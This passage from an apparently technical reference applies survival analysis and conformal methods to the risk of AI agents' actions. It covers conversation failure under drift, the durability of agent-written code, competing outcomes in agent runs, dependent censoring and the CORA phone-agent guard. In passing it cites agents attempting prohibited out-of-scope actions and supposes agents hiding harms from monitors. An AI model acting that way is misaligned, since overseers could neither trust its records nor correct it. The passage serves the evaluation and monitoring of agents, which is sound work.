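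The inputs were the language model, the subject, the difficulty, the length of the prompt and several measures of *semantic drift*. *Prompt-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the embeddings of two successive user prompts. *Cumulative drift* adds these distances up over the conversation. Some versions of the survival models also let the effect of drift differ between language models. The table gives the results on test data:

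| Survival model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, drift effects by language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Log-normal AFT | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| Log-logistic AFT | 0.874 | 0.187 |
| Weibull AFT, drift effects by language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All the models rank conversations about equally well, but the Cox models have nearly twice the integrated Brier score of the AFT models. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to violations of the proportional hazards assumption, which their tests rejected for prompt-to-prompt drift (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model).

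This explanation is doubtful because a Weibull AFT model with fixed inputs also has proportional hazards. The hazards of two conversations with scales $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ have the ratio $(\lambda_2/\lambda_1)^k$ at every turn. The Cox scores are also worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get, reaching 0.446 in the last two rounds. A Cox model's baseline makes its predictions match the total number of failures in the training data, so an error this large suggests a fault in how the researchers computed the curves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AFT models suit this problem better.

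### Whether drift summaries reveal a conversation's length

The Cox models take the drift at each turn as an input. The AFT models need one fixed set of inputs per conversation. Li and colleagues therefore gave them summaries of drift over the whole conversation, and those summaries could reveal the outcome.

Suppose every challenge after the first adds 0.3 to cumulative drift, and drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn 3 ends with a total of 0.6, and one that reaches turn 8 ends with 2.1. If the total is computed only up to the first wrong answer, an accelerated failure time (AFT) model can predict the time of failure from it, and would associate high cumulative drift with long survival. If the total instead covers all eight turns, it includes drift from prompts that came after the failure.

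Li and colleagues do report that cumulative drift is protective, with acceleration factors between 1.4 and 2.6. The log-normal AFT model's Brier score also points to a leak. It is 0.000 at round 8, although 52 of the 140 test conversations in the paper's monitoring experiment never failed. Predicting a 37% chance of survival for every conversation would score 0.23. A model could score zero only if its inputs revealed the outcomes or the score was calculated wrongly. For example, if the calculation counted the 52 conversations as failures at round 8, a model that predicted certain failure for every conversation would score zero.

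The paper argues that the protective effect is genuine because the Cox models show it too. Cox models compare conversations at the same turn, so length cannot leak into them in this way. But there are at least two other explanations:

- **Selection.** A conversation that is still correct after several large shifts probably concerns a question the language model knows well. As with the risky and safe changes in the first section, the fragile cases have already dropped out.
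- **The templates.** Two of the eight templates suggest a particular wrong answer, and the survival models had no input for the template. Drift may partly indicate which template the user has just used. This would also affect the finding that abrupt shifts are dangerous, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o.

The paper also contradicts itself on this point. It describes conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk ones. Landmarking would be a fairer test. The researchers could take the conversations still correct after turn 3 and use drift up to that turn to predict later failures.

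Li and colleagues also turned an AFT model into a monitor. At each turn $t$, it computes the risk of failure within the next two turns, $1-S(t+2)/S(t)$, and raises an alert if that risk exceeds a threshold. The monitor warned of 76% of the 88 failures in advance, with a median lead of two turns, and raised false alerts in 19% of the 52 conversations that never failed. A simple threshold on drift warned of 62% of the failures and raised false alerts in 32% of the conversations that never failed. If the monitor's inputs included summaries of the whole conversation, it could not achieve these results in live use. It is also unclear which conversations make up these 140, because 36,951 turns imply a test set of more than 800 conversations.

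### A lower bound on time to unsafe sampling

An AFT model predicts a whole distribution, and its probabilities are wrong if the assumed shape is wrong. Davidov and colleagues predict only a lower bound for each prompt, but they can prove a stronger guarantee. The bound is a number $L$ such that the first unsafe response should come no earlier than response $L$. The target might be for this to hold for 90% of new prompts.

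Their method is a form of *conformal prediction*, which adjusts a model's predictions on held-out data until they are right at a chosen rate. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict quantiles of the time to the first unsafe response. Write $\hat q_\tau(x)$ for the predicted quantile at level $\tau$.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, draw a sampling limit $C_i$ from a distribution that may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. Generate responses until one is unsafe or the limit is reached.
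3. For each level $\tau$, estimate how often the first unsafe response comes before the predicted quantile.
4. Use the highest level at which this estimate, and the estimate at every lower level, is at most 10%. The quantile at that level is the lower bound.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\hat\alpha(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\mathbf 1\{\tilde T_i<\hat q_\tau(X_i)\le C_i\}}{P(C_i\ge \hat q_\tau(X_i)\mid X_i)},$$

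where $\tilde T_i$ is the number of responses observed for prompt $i$. Only prompts with a high enough limit can test a given bound, so the estimate uses IPCW. Here, though, the researchers chose the distribution of the limits themselves, so they know the weights exactly.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, a budget of 5,000 responses and a predicted quantile of 50 for every prompt. Generating five responses per prompt would use up the budget without reaching response 50 on any prompt. Instead, the researchers could give each prompt a 10% chance of being selected, generate up to 50 responses for each selected prompt and skip the rest. If eight of the roughly 100 selected prompts produce an unsafe response before the 50th, each counts as ten prompts. The estimated failure rate is then 80/1,000, or 8%, so 50 is an acceptable bound.

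The researchers prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\log\frac1\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target failure rate and $\gamma$ is the largest possible weight. The guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of the quantile model, and the responses to a prompt may depend on one another. New prompts must come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

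The guaranteed coverage can be far below the target. In the example, where $\gamma$ is 10 and $\delta=0.1$, it is only 21%, against a target of 90%. With 100,000 calibration prompts it rises to 83%. These are worst cases, and actual coverage may be much closer to the target. Because large weights weaken the guarantee, Davidov and colleagues cap the largest weight and choose the limits that minimise the average weight within the budget. In tests with Llama 3.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts, they report more informative bounds than the alternatives.

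Coverage is also an average over prompts, so a bound that holds for 95% of them could still fail for every prompt in a dangerous minority.

The company could borrow the idea of designed censoring. If it can closely monitor only some changes for 90 days, it can choose them at random, with higher chances for changes that look risky when they are merged. It would then know the weights, provided monitoring does not end early for other reasons.

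### Twenty steps of waiting for a reward

Bogdanov and colleagues based the 20-step runs from the first section on the "marshmallow test", a psychology experiment on delayed gratification. An agent got one marshmallow if it took the early reward and two if it waited until the end.

The researchers varied four conditions: whether agents saw what others did, the age of the persona they played, how much the persona liked marshmallows, and whether the agent had to question itself before acting. This gave 64 combinations for each of eight language models. Agents took the early reward in 14,025 of the 84,540 runs, or 16.6%.

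The model was the simple discrete-time logistic regression from an earlier section, with a separate intercept for each step.

| Condition | Odds ratio for taking the reward |
|---|---|
| Child persona instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona instead of adult | 5.60 |
| Persona likes marshmallows instead of craving them | 0.45 |
| No stated liking instead of craving | 0.24 |
| Self-questioning required instead of optional | 1.10 |
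| Alone instead of seeing other agents' choices | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 8.65 would raise a hazard of 1% per step to 8%. The personas have the largest effects, and an agent told to play a child may simply be imitating a child accurately.

This regression gives all language models the same pattern over the steps, but the Kaplan-Meier curves differ between them. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to take the reward early, and Llama 3.1 8B had both early and late peaks. The regression would need separate step effects for each language model to reproduce these differences.

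The paper reports that the median time of taking the reward was about step 17, which conflicts with its other figures. About 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the average run lasted 16.5 steps. These figures are possible only if most of the agents that took the reward did so much earlier than step 17.

Bogdanov and colleagues say that their setting does not represent real deployment. The study is still a useful template for an experiment on agents, because its censoring is purely administrative and the researchers set every condition.

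### How long agent-written code stays unmodified

The studies of merged code come closer to the company's problem, since they follow real changes for months. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects. They fitted a Cox model stratified by project, which compared agents' code only with human code in the same project. They gave every merged change the same total weight, however many lines it added.

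Agent-written code lasted longer than human-written code. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had modified 28.0% of agent-written lines and 34.5% of human-written lines, and the hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). The difference came from assistants that work under a developer's supervision (mainly Copilot and Codex), which had a ratio of 0.76. Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous engineer, had a ratio of 0.95, with an interval that included 1.

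A test rejected proportional hazards, and splitting the follow-up showed why:

| Days after the merge | Hazard ratio, agent against human code | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 1.01 | 0.83 to 1.23 |
| 14–90 | 0.85 | 0.72 to 1.01 |
| Over 90 | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.80 |

Although the ratio averages 0.83, there was no difference in the first two weeks. Part of the later gap may be due to timing, because developers merged most of the supervised assistants' changes later in the year than the human ones. When the researchers compared changes merged in the same project and month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96, but few project-months had both kinds of change, so the estimate is imprecise.

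The study also tested predictions made at the time of the merge. A logistic regression using only a file's size and its number of recent changes predicted whether anyone would modify the file again with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the best model that read the words in the code. Predicting when the modification would come was much harder. The best models had an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.31 when choosing among four time periods, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The company should therefore include a file's history among its inputs, and check whether adding a language model that reads the code improves the predictions.

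### How measurement choices changed the verdict

The result was already fragile in the first study. When every line counted equally, the overall ratio was 0.91 and its interval ran from 0.69 to 1.20. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, returned to the same merged changes and ran 88 analyses that combined different defensible choices. The next table shows the effect of one choice, with code compared across all projects:

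| What counts once | Devin | Supervised assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Each merged change | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Each block of consecutive lines | 1.56 | 0.83 |

One merged change accounts for most of the shift in Devin's ratio. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of Devin's total, and only 4.8% of the lines it added were later modified. Without this change, the per-line ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. The company would face the same problem if it counted lines or files instead of changes.

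Other choices had similarly large effects:

- **Bundled and generated files.** Projects regenerate these files in bulk, which modifies every line at once, and 96% of such lines were in human changes. Keeping them made agent code look far more durable, with ratios below 0.4 for both groups.
- **Tracking lines by number.** A line's number changes when someone inserts code above it. In a hand-checked sample weighted to represent the tracked lines, only 36% of the modifications found this way were real, compared with 99% when the researchers followed each line through moves and renames.
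- **Treating lines as independent.** One commit can modify thousands of lines in a project, so they provide much less information than thousands of separate events. For Devin, the standard error of the log hazard ratio was 0.008 if lines were treated as independent and 0.38 if the calculation allowed for dependence within projects.

The result for Devin depended on the last choice. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when lines were treated as independent. With the larger standard errors, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce. Within projects, none of the 22 analyses found a difference. However, only 31 projects had both Devin and human code, so this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

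The finding that supervised assistants' code lasted longer was more consistent. It appeared in 13 of 22 analyses across projects and 11 of 22 within them, both more than chance would produce. The proportional hazards assumption failed in every model, so all these hazard ratios are averages of an effect that changes over time. Devin's code also seemed to be modified sooner in the first week. The researchers picked this window after seeing the curves, so they tested the effect by choosing a window on half the projects and checking it on the other half. The effect did not reappear in any of five such splits.

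### Modifications, corrections and harm

Many edits have nothing to do with harm. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin so they would pass an automatic style check. Each line counted as modified, but only 17 of the edits changed the structure of the code. Active projects also edit their files more often, so the hazard partly measures how busy a project is. A faulty line can also stay unmodified for months because nobody has noticed the fault.

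Corrective changes are a closer proxy for harm than modifications in general because someone had to find a problem first. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later commit. The hazard ratio of agent code against human code was 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45) for modifications of any kind and 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12) for corrective ones. By 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

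Total modifications alone would not show this difference. In the same data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unmodified at the end. This comparison favours the agents because their lines were newer on average and there had been less time to modify them.

The corrective result depends on classifying each commit's purpose correctly. Xia and Miller used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and one of them checked 100 commits by hand. When Rahman and colleagues repeated this design on their own data, the result changed with the classifier. They found that keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while three language models agreed with people about as well as two people did with each other (0.69 to 0.71, against 0.68). After they corrected for the language models' errors, about a quarter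 of the commits that modified each group's code were fixes. This share doesn't directly contradict a higher rate of fixes per line, but it isn't evidence that agents' code needs an unusual amount of repair.

Even a correctly labelled fix is an imperfect measure of harm. The fix may have prevented any damage, or it may have changed sound lines along with the faulty one. It also comes later than the start of any harm. A line rewritten for a new feature can no longer receive a fix, so Xia and Miller also fitted a model that treats other edits as competing events. This model gave a similar ratio of 1.46 for corrective changes.

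Reverts and security fixes are probably closer to harm than ordinary bug fixes, but they are rarer. Xia and Miller's hazard ratio was 1.42 for reverts (interval 0.57 to 3.54) and 1.20 for security fixes (interval 0.82 to 1.75). Neither estimate shows whether agents' code is more or less dangerous than human code.

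## Harm that is prevented, hidden or overtaken by another outcome

In Xia and Miller's study, the competing events were other edits. For the company, the obvious competing event is a rollback, which removes a change from the live service before it can cause an incident.

### Twelve months with rollbacks

Suppose that, of the changes still live and harmless at the start of each month, 2% cause harm during the month and the team rolls back another 10%. If the company treats rollbacks as censoring, the Kaplan-Meier method gives a 12-month risk of $1-0.98^{12}$, or 21.5%. But most changes do not stay live for 12 months. The cumulative incidence of harm, which allows for rollbacks, is only 13.1%:

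$$\sum_{m=1}^{12}0.02\times0.88^{\,m-1}=\frac{0.02}{0.12}\bigl(1-0.88^{12}\bigr)=0.131.$$

By the end of the year the team has rolled back 65.4% of the changes, and 21.6% are still live and harmless.

The 13.1% is the share of merged changes that will cause harm under the current rollback practice, so the company should use it to forecast incidents. The 21.5% is the risk if nobody rolled back any changes, assuming the rolled-back changes would have had the same hazard as the others. The company needs this second figure if it is considering rolling back fewer changes.

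Cumulative incidence depends on how often the team rolls back changes as well as on the code. If the team halved its rollback rate to 5% a month, the 12-month figure would rise to 16.6%, even though the code would be no more dangerous. A harm evaluator trained to predict cumulative incidence therefore becomes outdated when the team changes its rollback practice. It may also rate a type of change as safe only because the team rolls it back quickly.

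### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

The Aalen-Johansen estimator calculates cumulative incidence from censored records. For event $k$, it is

$$\hat F_k(t)=\sum_{t_i\le t}\hat S(t_i^-)\,\frac{d_k(t_i)}{Y(t_i)},$$

where $Y(t_i)$ counts the actions still at risk at $t_i$, and $d_k(t_i)$ counts how many of them have event $k$ then. $\hat S(t_i^-)$ is the Kaplan-Meier probability that no event of any type has occurred before $t_i$.

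Suppose the team rolled back change E from the first section's table on day 51 instead of switching off its monitoring. The incident on day 12 adds 1/8 to the cumulative incidence of harm, and those on days 30 and 45 add 0.146 each. The rollback lowers $\hat S$ from 0.583 to 0.438, so the incident on day 70 adds $0.438\times1/3$, or 0.146. The 90-day risk of harm is 56%, compared with 61% when E is treated as censored.

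In the peer-to-peer loan data that da Silva and Alvares audited, a loan repaid early could no longer default. The estimated 12-month risk of default was 22.2% when early repayment was treated as censoring and 20.0% with the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which treats it as a competing outcome. The overestimate was 0.2 percentage points for the safest credit rating and 3.9 for the riskiest.

Any model that predicts a hazard for each event can use the same sum. For example, a company could fit one Cox model for harm and another for rollbacks, then combine their hazards. For a fixed-horizon classifier, the company can label a change rolled back on day 20 as "no harm within 90 days" instead of treating it as an unfinished record, but only if it would still discover any damage the change did before the rollback.

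### Agent runs with three possible endings

The same mathematics applies within a single run of an agent. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models a run as a series of attempts. The run ends when the agent completes the task as authorised, stops safely (by declaring the task infeasible or asking a human) or causes an effect outside its permitted scope. A run that reaches its limit of $K$ attempts without any of these outcomes is censored. An out-of-scope effect is not necessarily harmful, but it is closer to harm than most of the events in the previous section.

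Write $s_t$, $g_t$ and $e_t$ for the hazards of completion, safe stopping and an out-of-scope effect at attempt $t$, and $d_t$ for the hazard that an external monitor ends the run. With $h_t=s_t+g_t+e_t+d_t$, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within $K$ attempts is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\bigl[(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{t-1})\bigr]\,e_t,$$

which becomes $\frac{e}{h}\bigl[1-(1-h)^K\bigr]$ if the hazards are constant.

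Bouke's example shows that the ratio of the hazards does not determine the probability of an out-of-scope effect within a limited number of attempts. Suppose completion and an out-of-scope effect are equally likely at each attempt, and nothing else can end the run. Within ten attempts, the probability of an out-of-scope effect is 0.092 if both hazards are 0.01 and 0.446 if both are 0.10. With unlimited attempts, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

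Safe stopping matters most when the agent cannot complete the task within its permitted scope. In that case $s=0$, and with no limit on attempts, the probability of an out-of-scope effect is $e/(e+g+d)$. If $e=0.01$, this probability is 100% when the agent has no way to stop and 20% when the safe-stop hazard is 0.04.

The model also splits $e_t$ into the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Bouke cites an experiment in which an AI model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in 41%. A record of effects alone would miss half of the runs with attempts, and would make the agent look better behaved whenever the company tightened the agent's permissions.

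Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. None reported every field needed to estimate the full model:

| What the evaluation recorded | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as outcomes in their own right | 20 |
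| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Step-by-step records released, at least partly | 26 |

Another 79 evaluations did not distinguish running out of attempts from failure, so they recorded censored runs as events. Some of these counts depend on judgement. When a second reader coded a sample of 30 evaluations, agreement on the detailed questions ranged from 50% to 80%. Even with every doubtful answer resolved in the evaluations' favour, no evaluation that released step-by-step records met all the conditions. The audit tests for what Bouke's own model needs, so an evaluation can fail it and still serve its original purpose.

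### Calibration when several events compete

D-calibration, described earlier, does not work properly for competing events. In the rollback example, the cumulative incidence of harm levels off at 0.02/0.12, or 16.7%, because the team eventually rolls back all the other changes. Even a correct model therefore never predicts a probability of harm above 16.7%, but passing the test requires values spread evenly up to 100%.

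In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) corrected this by dividing each prediction by its eventual maximum. They tested several models on an American cancer registry with three competing events: death from breast cancer, cardiac events and other causes. They trained each model on 10,000 patients and repeated the experiment five times.

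| Model | Calibration error | Runs that passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aalen-Johansen curve, the same for everyone | 0.05 | 5 of 5 |
| Random survival forest | 0.09 | 4 of 5 |
| DeepHit | 1.13 | 0 of 5 |
| SurvTRACE, a transformer | 1.34 | 0 of 5 |

For DeepHit and the forest, the errors that the paper lists for each event add up to about twice these totals, but the gap between the two models is similar. All the models used their default settings, and DeepHit might have done better with hyperparameters chosen by the integrated Brier score. For most models other than DeepHit, the error was largest for the rarest event. The forest's error was 0.08 for that event and 0.04 for each of the others. The company's harms are much rarer than its rollbacks, so the errors in predicting them may also be larger.

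Alberge and colleagues also propose a recalibration. At each time point, they compare the average prediction for each event with the Aalen-Johansen estimate on separate data, then shift every prediction for that event by the difference. This doesn't change how the predictions rank at that time. After recalibration, DeepHit passed the test in four of five runs instead of none. The forest's average predictions matched the Aalen-Johansen curve better than before, but it passed in none of the runs instead of four.

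A uniform shift can also give rare harms a negative probability. If the average predicted risk is 6% and the estimate is 4%, the shift subtracts 2 percentage points from every prediction, so an action with a predicted risk of 1% ends up at −1%. Setting such values to zero, or rescaling each action's probabilities to add up to 1, can change the ranking. Alberge and colleagues offer a second method, based on temperature scaling, that keeps the probabilities valid. It worked better on larger datasets.

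### Monitoring that ends because an action looks risky

A rollback appears in the company's records, but the company knows less when it stops monitoring a change. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes, and 100 cause harm by day 45. It then stops monitoring 200 of the other 900. Of the 700 it still monitors, 70 cause harm by day 90.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the 90-day risk is $1-0.9\times0.9$, or 19%. It assumes that 10% of the 200 unmonitored changes also caused harm between days 45 and 90. If the team stopped monitoring them because they looked troublesome, the share might be 30%, and the true risk would be 23%. The company's records would be the same whether none of these changes caused harm or all of them did, so from the records alone, the true risk could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

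This is why nobody can measure dependent censoring from survival data alone, a result that Lillelund and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by Tsiatis. Each record shows either the time of harm or the time observation ended, never both, so the data can't show how the two are related. Even with a million changes, the company would know the 10% figures very precisely but still know nothing about the group it stopped monitoring. Adding inputs helps only if they capture the team's reasons for stopping.

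Lillelund and colleagues used simulated data, in which they knew every true event time, to measure the damage. Each of 100 runs had 10,000 individuals, and about 70% to 75% of records were censored when censoring was dependent. The researchers fitted a Cox model and increased the dependence between event and censoring times, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (a rank correlation). Individuals whose events would come early then tended to leave observation early too. The table gives the model's average scores calculated from the true event times:

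| Dependence ($\tau$) | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.634 | 0.084 |
| 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.132 |
| 0.50 | 0.618 | 0.199 |
| 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.245 |

The model's ranking barely worsened, but its probabilities became about as inaccurate as predicting 50% for everyone at all times, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.157 when the dependence was strongest.

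An analyst with only the censored records might not notice the model getting worse, because the standard measures became increasingly biased as dependence grew and could suggest that it was improving. When da Silva and Alvares repeated the experiment at $\tau=0.5$, the two software libraries mentioned earlier gave values of about 0.75 and 0.68 for Uno's C-index, both higher than the true C-index without any dependence.

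### Harm that nobody records

When harm is concealed, the record continues to day 90 and wrongly shows no harm, whereas early censoring cuts the record short. Bouke distinguishes a monitor that stops a run, which creates a competing event, from one that only observes and does not affect the run. If an agent hides its actions from a monitor that only observes, data are missing and the estimated hazards are too low.

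Suppose 2% of changes cause harm and half of those harms stay hidden. A model trained on the records will predict 1%, and it will pass every calibration check in this reference because the test records also miss half the harms. Censoring weights cannot correct this, because the records with hidden harm look complete. If a newer agent hides its mistakes better than its predecessor, the model's predictions will also make the newer agent look safer.

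Harm can stay hidden for a long time before it is discovered. One incident in Bouke's audit took place on 18 June 2026. The developer detected it on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the event. A dataset built from public disclosures would not have included the incident at the end of a 90-day horizon.

The company can estimate how many harms it has missed by auditing a random sample of apparently harmless changes. If it closely inspects 500 of 10,000 such changes and finds five hidden harms, it can estimate that there are about 100 in total, with a 95% interval from roughly 30 to 230. The sample has to be random because the rate of harm among suspicious changes would be a poor guide to the rate among the rest. The estimate leaves out any harm that the auditors cannot recognise.

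### Actions that the evaluator blocks

Blocking the actions that a harm evaluator rates as risky can remove the data needed to improve the evaluator. In an earlier example, text edits, new features and billing changes had 90-day risks of 0.4%, 2% and 8%, and the company blocked every change with a risk above 5%. Without blocking, 1,000 changes of each kind would cause about 104 incidents. With blocking, the company sees about 24 incidents in 2,000 changes and no outcomes for billing changes.

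If the company trains the next evaluator on these records and counts blocked changes as harmless, the evaluator will learn that billing changes never cause harm. It will then allow them, and about 80 incidents will follow. Leaving the blocked changes out avoids this error, but the new evaluator then has to estimate their risk from other kinds of change.

The company also cannot tell whether the blocking was justified. If the true risk of billing changes were 1%, the records would look the same. Weighting does not help, because the company never observes the outcome of a billing change. If human reviewers make the final decision using information missing from the records, the censoring is also dependent. The changes they allow are then probably safer than blocked changes with the same score.

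Treating a block as a competing event gives the right forecast of incidents under the current policy, but not the risk that blocked actions would cause harm if the company allowed them, which is what the evaluator is supposed to predict.

### Logs, random exceptions and sensitivity analysis

The easiest remedy is to log every decision. For each action, the company should store the evaluator's score and version, the threshold, the final decision and the reason for any override. It should also record why monitoring ended. Bouke's proposed record for agent runs adds whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect, whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the system let it. The last field matters because in one audited incident an agent repeatedly tried to give up, but a misconfiguration kept the run going. Although logs cannot supply the missing outcomes, they let an analyst distinguish a rollback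 from a block or a lapse in monitoring, and the recorded reasons for ending monitoring can be used as inputs to the censoring model.

The company could let through a random 5% of the blocked changes that could do little damage, to see how often they cause harm. Each would count as 20 changes in the analysis. These weights are known exactly, as in the sampling study by Davidov and colleagues.

If the company lets through 50 of 1,000 changes it would normally block and four cause harm, the estimated risk is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%. If none cause harm, the risk could still be as high as 6%, so the result would not show that blocking changes above 5% was unnecessary. Exceptions can also cause real harm, so the company cannot responsibly make them for its most dangerous changes, and results from low-stakes changes may not apply to those. Extra supervision of the exceptions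 would make them look safer than they would be in ordinary use.

Where no new data can settle the matter, the company can at least find out how much its conclusion depends on the unknown dependence. A *copula* is a function that combines two separate distributions, here of the time to harm and the time to censoring, into a joint one. The Copula-Graphic estimator uses it to generalise the Kaplan-Meier curve:

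$$\hat S(t)=\varphi^{-1}\left(\sum_{t_i\le t}\left[\varphi\Bigl(\frac{n_i-d_i}{N}\Bigr)-\varphi\Bigl(\frac{n_i}{N}\Bigr)\right]\right).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number at risk at time $t_i$, $d_i$ is the number of harms and $N$ is the total number of actions. The function $\varphi$ sets the form and strength of the dependence. When $\varphi(u)=-\log u$, there is no dependence and the formula reduces to Kaplan-Meier.

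The team stopped monitoring 200 of the 1,000 changes. A Clayton copula, the type used in the simulations above, gives a 90-day risk of 19% with no dependence, 20% at $\tau=0.25$, 24% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.75. The dependence matters only if the company would make a different decision at 31% than at 19%, in which case it needs to find out why the team stopped monitoring those changes.

Da Silva and Alvares applied the same approach to the hard-drive model's scores, varying $\tau$ from 0 to 0.75. The integrated Brier score rose from 0.044 to 0.053, and the adjusted C-index fell from 0.868 to about 0.80, so the model still ranked drives well at every value of $\tau$ they tried.

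*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* bases a Brier score on this estimator. On 12 datasets with artificial dependent censoring and known event times, the score's average error was 12% to 16% lower than that of the usual weighted score. The gain is modest and depends on choosing a copula that cannot be verified from the data. In the paper's simulations, the error was not always smallest at the true $\tau$, so a company cannot find the right $\tau$ by picking the value that gives the best score.

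## When a fixed-horizon classifier is enough

A classifier that answers only "harm within 90 days?" is easier to build and explain than a survival model, and most machine-learning software can train one. It is enough for the company if four conditions hold:

1. Every decision depends on the risk at the same horizon.
2. The company has followed every labelled action to that horizon, or can estimate sound censoring weights.
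3. Actions old enough to have complete follow-up still resemble the agent's current ones.
4. The labels treat rollbacks and other competing events as the decision requires.

A classifier that predicts harm within 90 days is enough if the company would make the same decision whether the same harm was expected on day 5 or day 85. It is enough for a policy of blocking changes with a 90-day risk above 5%, but not for planning an on-call rota, because engineers need to know which week an incident is likely in.

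To check follow-up, the company should select actions by merge date and confirm that it knows each one's status at day 90. If it selected only actions with known outcomes, it would bring back the bias caused by dropping unfinished records.

As in the previous section, labelling a rolled-back change "no harm" works for forecasting incidents but not for deciding whether to roll back fewer changes.

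### Waiting for records to mature

With a 90-day horizon, the newest action with complete follow-up is 90 days old. If the company replaces its agent every 60 days, the newest usable records come from the previous version or the one before it, so the classifier is never trained on the current agent's actions.

A shorter horizon gives more recent training data but misses harms that appear later. A 30-day classifier could learn from the current agent's actions within weeks, but it would give a safe rating to the invoicing changes that fail at the quarterly billing run.

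The company can test whether its data is outdated by comparing the old and new agents' early harm rates. Suppose 1% of the old agent's changes caused harm within 30 days, and so did 20 of the new agent's first 1,000 changes that were followed for the full 30 days. The 95% interval for the new rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%, so a classifier trained on the old agent's changes probably underestimates the risk. If the early rates matched, that would be reassuring only about the first 30 days.

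### CORA: harm judged at each step

The conditions are easiest to meet when harm is visible immediately. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, then gives a risk score between 0 and 1. The Guardian is a pretrained vision-language model with a small output layer that produces the score.

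Annotators label each training step as harmful or not from the goal, the screen and the action, and are not allowed to look at what happened later. Every step therefore has a complete label and there is no censoring. ProbGuard's labels, described earlier, are complete for a similar reason. But the Guardian learns what looks harmful at the time, so it cannot learn to flag a permission that seems harmless but leads to a data leak a month later.

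The researchers gave harmful steps extra weight in training and left out some of the harmless ones, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% risk. They set the threshold by *conformal risk control*, which needs only a score that ranks steps usefully. Write $s_i$ for the score of step $i$ in a separate calibration set and $\ell_i$ for its label, which is 1 if the step is harmful. The method picks the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

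$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\mathbf 1(s_i\le\tau)}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the harm budget. With 1,000 calibration steps and a budget of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 harmful steps. On average, the share of new steps that are both harmful and executed then stays within the budget, provided the new steps come from the same source as the calibration steps.

The budget limits harmful executed steps as a share of all proposed steps, although the paper also describes it as a share of executed steps. If a guard let through only half the proposed steps, a 5% budget would allow 10% of the executed steps to be harmful.

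A second model, the Diagnostician, handles the steps the Guardian stops. It instructs the agent to abort or reconsider, or prompts the user to confirm. The guard also treats any on-screen text as evidence, never as an instruction, to resist messages meant to hijack the agent.

On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, the method chose a threshold of 0.952:

| Threshold | Steps executed automatically | Harmful steps executed, as a share of all steps |
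|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.77% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 89.02% | 1.86% |
| 0.952, chosen by the method | 89.95% | 2.42% |

CORA met its harm budget, but these percentages imply that raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 let through ten more steps, six of them harmful. Conformal risk control limits harm to a chosen level but does not check whether the last steps automated are worth the harm they add.

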